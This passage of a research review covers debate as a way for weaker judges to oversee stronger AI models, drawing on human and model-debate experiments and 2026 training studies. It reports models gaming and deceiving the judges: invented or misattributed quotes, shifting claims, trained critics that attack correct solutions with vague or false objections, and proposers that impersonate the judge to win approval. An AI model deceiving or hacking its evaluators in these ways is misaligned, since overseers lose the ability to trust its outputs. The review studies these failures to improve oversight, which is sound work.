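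In about two of the 24 wrong verdicts, the opponent exposed a false statement by the honest debater. Michael and colleagues expect the norm to work better as debaters improve, because strong honest debaters should make fewer such mistakes. They also suggest that judges could announce rules at the start, such as requiring debaters to respond to every claim. That rule would directly penalise debaters who ignore a question, but a debater could exploit it by making many small claims to fill up the opponent's turns.

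*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk about this research, includes a similar proposal. Judges would accept arguments only from debaters who were clearly acting in good faith under agreed rules, and the opposing debater would help enforce those rules. The New York experiments didn't test formal rules of this kind.

### Would better liars have won?

The dishonest debaters were skilled at arguing, but they didn't always try hard. In another randomly selected debate, about how widely a people called the Uxen were spread across the galaxy, the dishonest debater used their second turn to ask the judge to vote for them because it would make them happy. The judge assigned a 99% probability to the right answer.

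Michael and colleagues fear that dishonest debaters missed stronger strategies, but the transcripts can't easily show whether they did. To check, someone would have to invent a better dishonest argument, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have answered it.

Honest debaters also had room to improve, given the 46% figure for unused evidence. The researchers think better debaters and more careful judges could raise accuracy. Bowman is more cautious in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a set of slides about the same experiments. After many months of intensive work, Bowman thought there might be few easy ways left to improve accuracy on these stories, and asked whether human judges have blind spots that training can't remove.

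A dishonest debater would have to find such a blind spot before anyone could measure it, and people who debate a few dozen times may never find one. Michael and colleagues thought a thorough search might become practical only once AI systems could debate well. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained models to debate mathematics problems and concluded that, with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless extra rules restrict them.

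## Language models debating the same short stories

Michael and colleagues also had GPT-4 argue both sides of 87 debates, with human judges and under the rules written for human debaters. The judges were right 78% of the time, compared with 84% when people debated, a difference that could be due to chance.

GPT-4 used its turns much less effectively than people did, though. Thirty-five percent of the text it quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for human debaters. A pair of GPT-4 debaters quoted 127 new characters per round, out of a possible 500, while a pair of people quoted 362. On a five-point scale, judges rated GPT-4's clash at 1.6 and people's at 2.5, and its evidence at 2.2 against 2.5. Judges often said it was hard to get new quotes from GPT-4 even when they asked for them.

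When a judge asked for new evidence and got an old quotation, the effect was much the same as stalling, because the judge lost points for the extra round and learned nothing from it. Judges of GPT-4's debates scored −1.20 on average, which is worse than if they had stopped at once without favouring either answer.

Lack of skill explains this better than evasion does. The figures combine honest and dishonest debaters, and an honest debater has no reason to withhold evidence. GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers. When judges questioned it without an opponent, they were right 87% of the time if it was defending the wrong answer but only 74% if it was defending the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing, or that they hadn't worked hard enough on its instructions.

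The instructions probably mattered. While preparing their own debates, Khan and colleagues found that models often repeated themselves or added to their own case unless the prompt for each round told them to attack the opponent's case.

### Choosing the most persuasive of sixteen arguments

Khan and colleagues told each model to give the judge context in the first round, criticise the opponent's argument in the second and answer the opponent's criticism in the third. The model planned each turn in a private scratchpad, where it listed quotes it might use. Both sides received the same prompt, which said that judges would mark them down for unverified quotes and repetition and reward them for exposing a misleading quote.

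They then used best-of-16 selection, in which a debater wrote 16 versions of each argument and the top-scoring one went into the debate. A copy of GPT-4-Turbo that hadn't read the story scored how likely each version was to persuade a judge. Because both debaters wrote at the same time, the scoring model received a stock sentence in place of the opponent's upcoming argument, in which the opponent simply claimed to be right.

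When GPT-4-Turbo argued both sides, a GPT-4-Turbo judge picked the right answer 76% of the time and human judges did so 88% of the time. With only the question and the two answers, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 48% of the time and human judges were right 60% of the time.

Selecting for persuasiveness could have favoured evasive arguments. To check, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection and revision. The more persuasive a debater was overall, the more it gained from defending the right answer. Judges were also more accurate when copies of a more persuasive model debated each other. But selection can only pick from what a model already writes, so dishonest debaters could not develop new tactics through practice.

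### Invented quotes and confessions

Some debaters made up quotations. Khan and colleagues counted a quote as fake if it was longer than seven words and an automatic comparison found no overlap with the text. Weaker debaters invented more quotes and repeated more of them, while GPT-4-Turbo mostly used long, verified ones. The counts combine honest and dishonest debaters, so they don't show which group invented more.

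Labelling quotes as unverified did little until the judge was told how to use the labels. Khan and colleagues tested this on 150 questions by changing the labels in finished debates. With their first judge prompts, marking either side's quotes as unverified made almost no difference to a model judge's accuracy. They then explained the labels more fully and told the judge to consider whether the verified quotes gave it reason to trust each debater. After that, the judge was usually right when the dishonest debater's quotes were marked unverified and often wrong when the honest debater's were.

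Some dishonest debaters also conceded, accepting the opponent's answer or pointing out mistakes in their own argument even when prompted not to. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the models' earlier training, which rewards honesty.

Khan and colleagues tried giving the dishonest debater tips on how to deceive. Judges became more accurate, usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. A researcher looking only at accuracy would have mistaken this for an improvement in debate. The team therefore rated prompts by how often debaters won when arguing both sides, so that confessions counted against a prompt. They also repeated the assigned answer to the model and chose tempting wrong answers that had some support in the story.

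These measures made concessions rarer, but the models playing the dishonest debaters still tended toward honesty. Kenton and colleagues have the same concern about their own debates, and both teams want tests with models trained only to be helpful. The 88% figure may overstate how well judges would do against a debater willing to lie.

### A lesson that moved from the hike to the dinner table

In one of the published debates, a model shifts its claim. The question is who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters of a story. In both answers, she is Eddie's friend and neighbour and goes on a hike with him. In the right answer, they look for radioactive rock, find none and have lunch, while in the wrong one, Eddie teaches her all about isotopes on the hike.

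The honest debater opens with lines about searching for uranium and eating sandwiches. The dishonest debater quotes a line that places the hike near the college, then a long verified passage in which Eddie explains what happens inside an atomic pile. The dishonest debater claims that Eddie gave this explanation during the hike, but nothing in the passage shows where he was speaking.

In the second round, the honest debater says that the explanation came later, over dinner, and quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. Both debaters write at the same time, so the dishonest one hasn't seen this when it calls the hike "an educational journey" and gives another passage of Eddie's physics.

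In the third round, the dishonest debater has to respond to the dinner. It says that a focus on timing overlooks Teena's "ongoing learning experience" and that her role as a learner "extends beyond a single dinner conversation", but it doesn't deny that the lesson happened at the dinner. As new evidence, it offers a line in which Eddie tells Teena about a dream. It says the dream touches on isotopes because Eddie mentions a Geiger counter.

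The debater first claimed that a lesson took place on the hike, then changed this to a process of learning that runs through the story. The new version is much harder to refute, but it no longer supports the debater's answer, which says that the teaching happened on the hike. Debaters have to defend the same answer in every round, even if they reword their arguments. The judge noticed that the conversation seemed to take place at the dinner and assigned 85% probability to the right answer.

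In this debate, the honest debater used the same two lines, about searching and sandwiches, in all three rounds, while the dishonest debater brought something new each time. Counting repeated quotes would therefore have wrongly singled out the honest debater.

### A real quote from the wrong speaker

In another debate, the honest debater's repetition hurt its case. The question is what Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, the narrator asks Paul what he is doing on Earth. Paul says he is researching for a meat trust whose customers enjoy humanoid flesh, then asks the narrator the same question. The narrator is scouting for tourists who like to watch wars.

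The dishonest debater quotes the narrator's reply word for word but attributes it to Paul. The honest debater correctly says that the line belongs to the narrator, but supports this only by quoting Paul's own reply again. In the second round, the dishonest debater accepts that Paul mentions the meat trust and calls it "an additional detail". In the third, it says that the narrator asks Paul what he is doing on Earth and that Paul answers with the line about tourists, leaving out the real answer, which comes between the question and that line.

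The honest debater could have settled the matter by quoting the narrator's question together with the first words of Paul's reply. Instead, it repeated the same quote in all three rounds, leaving out the words "I asked him" just before it. The judge complained that no verified text showed who was speaking and assigned the wrong answer a 55% probability, partly because the software had highlighted the dishonest debater's quote, which the judge took as a sign that Paul had said it.

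### Why human judges picked wrong answers

Khan and colleagues read every debate in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates, or about 57 verdicts. The table lists the main causes alongside those from the New York debates between people. A verdict can again have several causes.

| Cause | People debating | GPT-4-Turbo debating |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
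| Honest debater didn't respond properly to the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| Judge misread the debate or missed a clear point | 38% | 25% |
| False intuition misled the judge | 29% | 5% |

The most common problem was that the honest debater didn't quote a line from the story that proved the right answer or disproved something the opponent had said. Often it repeated an earlier quote instead. In another 26% of the wrong verdicts, quotes could not easily show the right answer. None of the wrong verdicts involved an honest debater using unverified quotes.

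So judges were fooled mostly when the honest debater refuted badly, and clever evasion seems to have mattered less. But as in New York, no label covered a dishonest debater dodging a point. If a dishonest debater shifted its claim and the opponent failed to follow, Khan and colleagues would probably have recorded this as a poor response by the honest debater. They listed the debate about Paul under poor use of evidence, although the dishonest debater attributed a quote to the wrong speaker three times.

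When Khan and colleagues added up the confidence that different judges gave each answer, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a newly generated debate on the question, so combining their judgments could have cancelled out careless judging, unlucky choices of quotes, or both.

### Quotes without arguments

Khan and colleagues tested the quote rule by letting debaters use only arguments, only quotes, or both, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, since a dishonest debater could then claim anything. It was highest with quotes alone, and clearly higher than with both.

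The debaters' own words therefore helped the dishonest side on balance. This fits the first New York experiments, in which snippets from the story helped human judges but written arguments added nothing. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments anyway because a list of quotes is unnatural for people to read. A debate made only of quotes would also be useless for questions that no text answers.

### Length limits

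Khan and colleagues ran a small tournament in which GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 wrote arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words. The GPT-4-Turbo judge tended to favor the longer ones, so padding could help a debater win.

In the main experiments, the researchers asked debaters for 100-word arguments and rejected any shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. They also told debaters not to end with a summary, because summaries wasted words. If too few arguments passed the filter, the software shortened the long ones to fit the limit.

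Human judges seem to have needed this protection less. In an earlier batch of debates, some arguments had 80 to 110 words and others 300 to 350. People's accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across all the batches with GPT-4 debaters. Nine of the 16 judges who answered a survey said longer arguments were easier to judge. A tight limit can also hurt the honest side. In the debate about Paul, neither debater had room to quote the whole conversation, which would have shown who said what.

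### More rounds

Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions and found that extra rounds did not help the honest debater, even though they gave it more chances to expose a dodge. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same as the debate went on, while GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round. Khan and colleagues concluded that dishonest debaters become more persuasive to model judges over time.

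Their scoring model seems to show the reverse. When GPT-4-Turbo scored candidate arguments for best-of-16 selection, its estimate of the dishonest debater's chance of winning fell each round, while its estimate for the honest debater rose.

The two results can both be true. The clear fall in accuracy came from a weak judge, while the scores came from a strong model. A strong reader may become more confident in the right answer as evidence builds up, while a weak one may lose track of the evidence. Accuracy also records only which answer the judge picks, so it would not change if GPT-4-Turbo's confidence in a right answer rose from 70% to 90%. The scoring model also had an easier task, because it compared each argument with a stock sentence instead of the opponent's real reply.

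On this reading, the GPT-4-Turbo judge's flat accuracy doesn't mean that dishonest debaters were getting more persuasive. Khan and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly. None of the 16 human judges in their survey usually decided after the first round, and seven thought more than three rounds would be useful.

### Questions from the judge

Human judges who could question the debaters after each round were right exactly as often as those who read a finished debate, and model judges did slightly worse when a model asked questions. Khan and colleagues found this surprising because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

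Khan and colleagues compared the two conditions directly, so this is better evidence than the New York team's impression that questions had helped. But their judges had only two chances to ask, and the debate always ended after the third round. In the New York debate about "The Cool War", the judge had to ask twice for a missing passage, and the honest debater then used it to win. Under Khan and colleagues' rules, the passage would have arrived in the final round, too late for the opponent to respond.

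The debaters' prompt also told them to answer the judge's questions in whatever way best supported their own side, and reminded them that winning mattered more than "absolute honesty". Khan and colleagues did not test a rule requiring debaters to answer directly.

### Mathematics, science and general knowledge

Debate worked less well when the judge could see everything the debaters could. Before settling on stories, Khan and colleagues tried GPT-4 as both debater and judge on ten sets of questions. Debate beat asking the model directly on only one set, a test of common misconceptions. On factual questions, a dishonest debater often couldn't construct a persuasive false proof, and it conceded or acknowledged the error it had planted in its own solution. On very hard science questions, the debaters knew too little to make a good case for either answer.

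Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each and Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater. On tasks with a hidden text, all but the weakest judge did better with a debate than alone, though reading the text was better still. On the other tasks, debate gave weaker judges little or no help. A Gemini Pro 1.5 judge, as capable as the debaters, did worse with a debate than without one on text questions.

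They describe the arguments as cogent and well structured, but they measured the judges' verdicts, not the debaters' tactics. A debater could have dodged a question in any of these debates without affecting the results, as long as the judge still chose the same answer.

Some of their comparisons bear on stalling. Cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference to accuracy, and neither did letting one debater read the other's argument before writing its own. That debater also got the last word, which should have helped a model skilled at saving a false claim for the end. Choosing the best of four arguments didn't help judges either, so the advantage Khan and colleagues found from selection may not extend far beyond short stories.

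### Judges who summarise and judges who check

More capable models have done better on such tasks. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (June 2026) reported debates about code, logic puzzles and mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second, the critic, decides whether to agree with it and explains why. The two can then reply to each other, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct.

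Judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. A judge who approved every solution Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for the logic puzzles would be right about 61% of the time but would score only 0.378. Debate improved the score in five of eight combinations of models and subject, compared with letting a proposer defend its solution unopposed. When Gemini 3.1 Pro debated logic puzzles with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the score rose from 0.766 to 0.906.

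One of the five gains came mostly from undoing the harm caused by one-sided persuasion. When OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B debated mathematics with the smaller gpt-oss-20B as judge, the judge scored 0.746, up from 0.682 with an unopposed proposer. But the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, with no argument for it.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a judge needs a minimum level of ability to benefit from debate, and that this level depends on the subject. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, gained nothing from debate in code or mathematics, while gpt-oss-20B gained in mathematics but not in code. The critic must also be better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad, or it has nothing to add.

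Judges below the threshold tended to summarise the arguments instead of checking them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, an earlier paper covering only code and logic, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had done its own checking. On code, gpt-oss-20B had done so in 82% of cases with an unopposed proposer but only 31% after a full debate. The judges that benefited from debate checked in at least 91% of cases. A judge that only summarises would be easy to evade, since it can summarise a vague reply as smoothly as a precise one.

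Even the better judges may have relied on the critic more than these figures suggest. The stronger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right, meaning it classified most solutions correctly, but only 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which accounts for some of the fall, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges were largely accepting the critic's opinion without checking it. The review of checking covered only correct verdicts, so it can't show what judges did when a critic misled them.

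The stronger judges did no better when they also read the replies than when they read only the solution and the critic's first comment. When Qwen3-4B judged mathematics, replies lowered the score from 0.625 to 0.575. Extra rounds had similarly confused GPT-3.5-Turbo.

These debates provide little evidence about deliberate evasion because no model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. Julian Michael, who led the New York study, said the set-up sounded less like adversarial debate than "a scaffolded grader" and asked for plain accuracy figures. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial and replied that debate had raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points on logic puzzles, 7.6 on code with the stronger Qwen models, and 2.5 and 5 in the two successful mathematics combinations.

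The researchers first had two models each propose a solution and defend it. They dropped this format because a debater scored only on the quality of its own answer had no reason to engage with its opponent. A scoring rule can therefore lead debaters to ignore each other's arguments even when they don't intend to evade them.

Kenton and colleagues thought later rounds might become more useful if models were trained to debate and learned to answer their opponents better. Elasky and colleagues plan to train models both in their own game and in one where only one side can win. They expect longer training to give debaters more opportunity to exploit the rules.

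## Language models trained to win debates

Training a model to win debates, unlike selecting its best arguments, changes what it writes. Each winning tactic becomes a little more likely in the next debate, so after thousands of debates the model may rely on a tactic it almost never used at the start.

### Opening statements with no replies

In 2023, Anthropic published an update on experiments in which Ansh Radhakrishnan trained versions of Claude 2 to debate questions from QuALITY. In earlier attempts at the company, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore had each debater write a single statement without seeing the other's, and try to anticipate objections. The judge saw both statements but not the story the question was about, and software marked the verified quotes.

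One model argued both sides. The side the judge preferred received a reward equal to the judge's margin of preference, and the other side lost the same amount. The judge was also a model, and it learned from the correct answers to 1,586 questions while the debater trained.

On 500 other questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A judge that saw no debate stayed at about 67%, so the arguments helped the trained judge. But the rise in accuracy came from training the judge. More skilled debaters won more often but did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

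Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and thought the debaters had learned to find better evidence. The debaters could quote as much as they liked, but the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant, so they had not learned to overwhelm the judge with quotations. The experiment is a weak test of evasion because neither debater had a question or objection to avoid.

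### Debaters who learned to quote more

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) gave each debater a second turn to answer its opponent. They first trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to imitate debates by people in New York and by GPT-4-Turbo, then had it debate itself. At each of its turns, one debater wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. The researchers used the judge's final confidence to determine which version had worked better and trained the model to prefer it.

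The judge was a copy of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts. Without this training, it sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate, even though the debaters received no reward for accuracy. When Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants to persuade the same judge with no opponent, accuracy didn't improve.

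Debaters and consultants also learned to use quotes differently. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. Consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech came from their first. GPT-4 had also repeated its quotes in the New York experiment, probably because it lacked skill, but these consultants became more repetitive as they learned to win. An opponent presenting new evidence would have made the repetition easier to notice.

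The debaters' new skills also worked on an untrained GPT-4o judge that they had not trained against. Their win rates with this judge and with the original judge had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for consultants was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of the original judge.

Arnesen and colleagues found that refutation contributed little to the judge's accuracy. When the judge saw two consultants argue for opposite answers without having seen each other's speeches, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for real debates. Accuracy was also the same in one-turn debates, which left no room for replies, as in two-turn debates. Either the debaters weren't refuting each other well or the judge wasn't using their refutations.

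One published debate suggests that the debaters were at least partly to blame. They argue over whether a family is travelling together to colonise planets or to make money. Each quotes a relative, then accuses the other of misinterpreting its quotation. The debater arguing for money also quotes the grandfather grumbling that the '23 models "never were any good", and claims that this supports a financial motive because the family regrets buying their vehicle. The quote is real and the speech sounds like a reply, but a bad purchase has nothing to do with why the family is travelling.

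The results show that a debater could have ignored its opponent without much reducing its chances of winning with this judge. Arnesen and colleagues did not count unanswered points, so their results don't show how often debaters did this.

### A proposer and a critic

In July 2026, a small research team reported training debaters without assigning them answers to defend. A proposer solves a competition mathematics problem, a critic comments on the solution, and a judge decides whether to accept it. In a longer version, the proposer replies to the criticism and the critic speaks again before the judge decides.

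Qwen3-30B played both roles, reasoning privately before writing the solution and the first criticism. The researchers used the harder problems from the MATH dataset. They tried two judges, the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B and an untrained copy of Qwen3-30B. Neither judge saw the correct answers.

At each training step the model held 512 debates, eight on each of 64 problems. The researchers compared each proposer's reward with the average for the eight proposers on that problem, and did the same for critics. They also trained one proposer with no critic and another rewarded directly for correct answers. They expected the debates to produce better solutions than the judge could alone, but worse ones than training on the answers.

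With the Llama judge, proposers became more accurate on problems outside the training set in every condition, and those trained with a critic finished between the other two groups. With the Qwen judge, the conditions were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start.

But in the longer debates with Llama, agreement between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell sharply after about 50 steps, mainly because the judge was rejecting correct solutions. The judge also rejected more correct solutions with Qwen, but the increase was slower and smaller. This is judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, making the verdicts less accurate.

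### Harsh criticism of correct solutions

The researchers read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. It would call a correct solution incomplete and "not sufficient as a proof", and repeat the accusation. The researchers call this a spurious critique.

Such criticism is hard to answer because it doesn't identify a wrong step. If the critic says that line four divides by zero, the proposer can show that it doesn't. If the critic says that the argument isn't a complete proof, the proposer can only insist that it is or add more detail, which the critic can also call inadequate. The problems ask for an answer, so a missing step in the explanation may not matter.

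The researchers attribute this to the reward: the critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution, so it gains nothing by conceding that a solution is correct. The problem grows as the proposer improves. If 90% of the proposer's solutions are correct, an honest critic facing a perfect judge can win at most one debate in ten, and a critic can win more often only by getting correct solutions rejected.

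### Agreeing first and attacking last

In the longer debates, the critic also learned to change sides. In its first comment, it would say that the proposal appeared correct. After the proposer's reply, it would use its final turn to declare it "INCORRECT". The researchers call this a back-stab.

Agreeing at first and criticizing later is a form of refusal to commit. The proposer has to use its only reply without knowing what the criticism will be, and the critic attacks once the proposer can no longer respond. The dishonest debater in OpenAI's iceberg debate also used a turn to assert nothing that could be false, but its opponent could still repeat the question.

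A judge comparing the critic's two comments would see that they contradict each other. OpenAI's researchers had designed cross-examination to expose such contradictions, but the emphatic language of the final turn seemed to sway the weak judge anyway. A contradiction alone therefore isn't enough to protect a judge who gives too much weight to the last speech.

The critic spoke last in both versions of the debate. Speaking last made no significant difference in Kenton and colleagues' debates, but models not trained to win debates may not use the advantage. A critic rewarded for winning can learn that a false accusation is safest in its final turn, when the opponent can no longer reply.

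### How solutions improved while verdicts got worse

The proposer could still improve while the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the proposer's training depends on which of its solutions do better than others, not on whether most of them win.

Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 90% of correct solutions and 98% of wrong ones. A correct solution is still five times as likely to win as a wrong one. Because the researchers compared each reward with others on the same problem, the proposer would still learn to prefer correct solutions. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, likewise argues that the judge's signal needs to be informative only on average.

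Whether the hacking matters therefore depends on what people want from the debate. Those who only want a better problem-solver can discard the critic after training. But a judge that rejects most correct solutions is of little use to people who want to know whether a particular solution is right. And if the critic eventually got every solution rejected, the proposer would have nothing left to learn from.

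The evidence for both results is preliminary. The researchers show each protocol for only one random seed, so another run might give a different curve, although other runs looked similar. They had hoped for a positive result and worked harder on the prompts for debates than on the prompts for the proposer without a critic. They published transcripts for 20 randomly chosen problems at six points in training, but they don't say how often the critic used either tactic. The transcripts are therefore strong evidence that a critic can learn these tactics but weaker evidence of how reliably it will.

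### Choosing among thousands of possible debates

Arcadia Alignment looked for similar effects without training a model. In its main 2026 experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. Each problem took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500. Weaker open models judged the results, usually by answering yes or no without reasoning first.

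The researchers could then simulate a more skilled proposer by choosing solutions that did well with the judge, and a more skilled critic by choosing criticisms that hurt the proposer's results. They used 28 problems in programming, grid puzzles and Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Sonnet usually got these problems wrong, which left room for improvement.

Without a critic, selecting more persuasive programs made the judge accept more of them, but fewer of the selected programs were correct. Adding a critic reversed both effects. Adding a reply from the proposer raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles. On Lean proofs, a critic helped but the reply lowered accuracy. Giving the proposer more time to think helped less than adding a critic and a reply on programming and puzzles, but more on Lean.

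Selecting better criticisms or replies made almost no overall difference. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's score over several criticisms helped a lot, while picking the most damaging one usually added little. The critic was told never to concede, so some of its criticisms may have been spurious. It is mildly reassuring that even the most damaging ones did not ruin the judge's ability to rank solutions.

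But the attacks weren't always sound. In one example, the proposer's program uses a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a branching network. Two critics test it on three points in a line, starting in the middle, where the formula gives 6. One critic also gets 6, but calls the match accidental and claims the formula must fail elsewhere. The judge still gives the program a 59% chance of being correct. The other critic gives the true answer as 4, and the judge's estimate drops to zero.

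Arcadia Alignment presents the second criticism as a successful counterexample, but the true answer is 5. The first move always reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four moves on average. The formula does fail, as the critic claimed, but the critic gave the wrong number as proof. That specific number gave the judge a reason to reject the program, though the judge evidently didn't check it.

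Vague criticism can also come from a critic who is on the right side. Another program in the experiment was wrong, but the critic couldn't find an input that made it fail. The critic worked through an example, admitted that the program gave the right answer, and said that a case with more steps could go wrong. Anyone trying to punish spurious criticism would have to distinguish this critic from one attacking a correct program.

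### A critic with a word limit

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind in August 2026, reports the most encouraging training result. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The problems were like those in a difficult American mathematics competition, and the judge could solve only about two-thirds of them. In the main experiment, the proposer wrote a solution, the critic wrote one comment, and the judge gave eight separate verdicts. The proposer's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

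With no critic, the proposer's accuracy rose to 72.6%, then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there, and the judge's verdicts tracked the correct answers for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic. The researchers consider the lasting accuracy more important than the extra two points, because without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training before accuracy fell.

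By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions from the proposer without a critic included remarks in which it impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. It had no opponent whose objections it could avoid, but it invented approval of its own work. In one solution, it calculates that there are 128 possible orders in which a secretary could type letters after lunch. It then writes "Bob can't find flaws", using the critic's name, and predicts an easy win. The correct answer is 704. The proposer wrongly assumes that the ninth letter is always the first one typed after lunch, when it could already be finished or could arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. The judge accepted the solution.

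These tactics disappeared when a real critic took part, though the critic developed its own. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later. Sometimes it found a real gap in the solution, and at other times it objected to the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether the numbers were real or complex. With Flash Lite as the judge, this objection occasionally won a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority. Dishonest debaters in OpenAI's physics experiments had also complained that questions were underspecified.

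The judge could also resist a more direct bluff. In one debate about a geometric sequence, the proposer correctly checks whether the first term could be zero. The critic claims that this check contradicts the rest of the solution and leaves other answers possible. The judge works through the algebra, finds no contradiction and accepts the solution.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* limits the length of the critic's comments. In preliminary runs with no word limit, the comments grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate. The researchers explain in a post about the paper that they had to add a limit because the proposer's accuracy collapsed without one. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, and got similar results. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the proposer stayed accurate.

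### What happened when the judge was weaker

The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and it added bold type and capital letters for emphasis.

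Letting the proposer reply made the verdicts more reliable. Final accuracy with the reply came close to what the stronger judge achieved without it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* includes a debate in which the critic tells the judge to examine the proposer's calculus carefully but doesn't name an error. The proposer answers that the calculation is standard and correct, and the judge correctly accepts the solution.

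That criticism is too vague to be false. But one of the critic's prompts instructed it to respond this way whenever it couldn't find a mistake, so the vagueness may have come from the prompt rather than training. The proposer also argued poorly, and its replies came to include capital letters and accusations against the critic.

### Why the results differ

The three 2026 experiments agree that adding a critic can improve solutions. They disagree about what happens to the judge.

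| | July 2026 study | Arcadia Alignment | *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Training | Selection without training | Training |
| Problems | Competition mathematics | Programming, puzzles, Lean proofs | Harder competition mathematics |
| Who speaks last | Critic | Critic or proposer | Critic or proposer |
| Limit on each criticism | 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs | 50 to 150 words |
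| Effect on the judge | Rejected more correct solutions | Critic reduced hacking on programming and Lean | Verdicts stayed reliable for longer |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in who is hacking the judge. A proposer hacks the judge by getting wrong solutions accepted, and a critic does it by getting correct ones rejected. Adding a critic makes it harder for the proposer to hack the judge but gives the critic a chance to do so. In debates between untrained models, Elasky and colleagues mostly found the benefit of adding a critic. Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The July critic learned to get correct solutions rejected more often.

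Google DeepMind's researchers think the July team's problems were too easy. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of them, so a critic had few real mistakes to find, and the July team had limited how much the model could write. An honest critic has more chances to win on harder problems. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also used different models, judges and training methods, and nobody has changed only the difficulty.

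The word limit probably matters at least as much. With no limit, Google DeepMind's critic dominated its judge too, so the paper's success depends on a rule the July study lacked. Both training experiments suggest that a stronger judge also helps, though a judge as strong as the debaters didn't stop the hacking in the July study.

The effects of extra rounds are harder to compare because the number of turns determines which debater speaks last. In the two experiments where a third turn helped, the proposer used it to answer the critic. The July study added a fourth turn, which let the critic attack again with no reply from the proposer. These results support giving the proposer a reply, but they don't support longer debates in general.

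Selection may also miss tactics that training would find, because it treats each problem separately. A trained critic can learn a criticism that works on every problem, such as calling each solution incomplete. Arcadia Alignment says its method can't study this kind of universal judge hacking.

The difference between selection and training may explain another conflict in the results. A more skilled critic brought little benefit under selection, whereas Google DeepMind's preliminary training runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one. A proposer can learn what a fixed critic misses over long training, but choosing the best of a few solutions gives it much less opportunity to do so.

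### Which repairs researchers have tested

The word limit is the best-tested fix, although the researchers give no detailed figures for the runs without it. However, a critic limited to 50 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake. Allowing the proposer to reply helped in a direct comparison with the weakened judge, but made no difference with the ordinary one.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that critics told to be honest behaved the same way after training as critics told to find the strongest case against the solution. The honesty prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker", told it to confirm correct solutions and described misleading the judge as a failure. The critics behaved the same way because both groups received their reward only when the judge rejected the solution.

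The researchers also tried rewarding a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, including when the solution was right. This removes the incentive to attack every solution, but the critic improved only slowly. The same model learned to classify solutions well when its reward depended on its own verdict, so it could recognise mistakes but had trouble persuading the judge. Training the critic this way also requires the correct answers, which nobody would have for the tasks debate is meant to help with.

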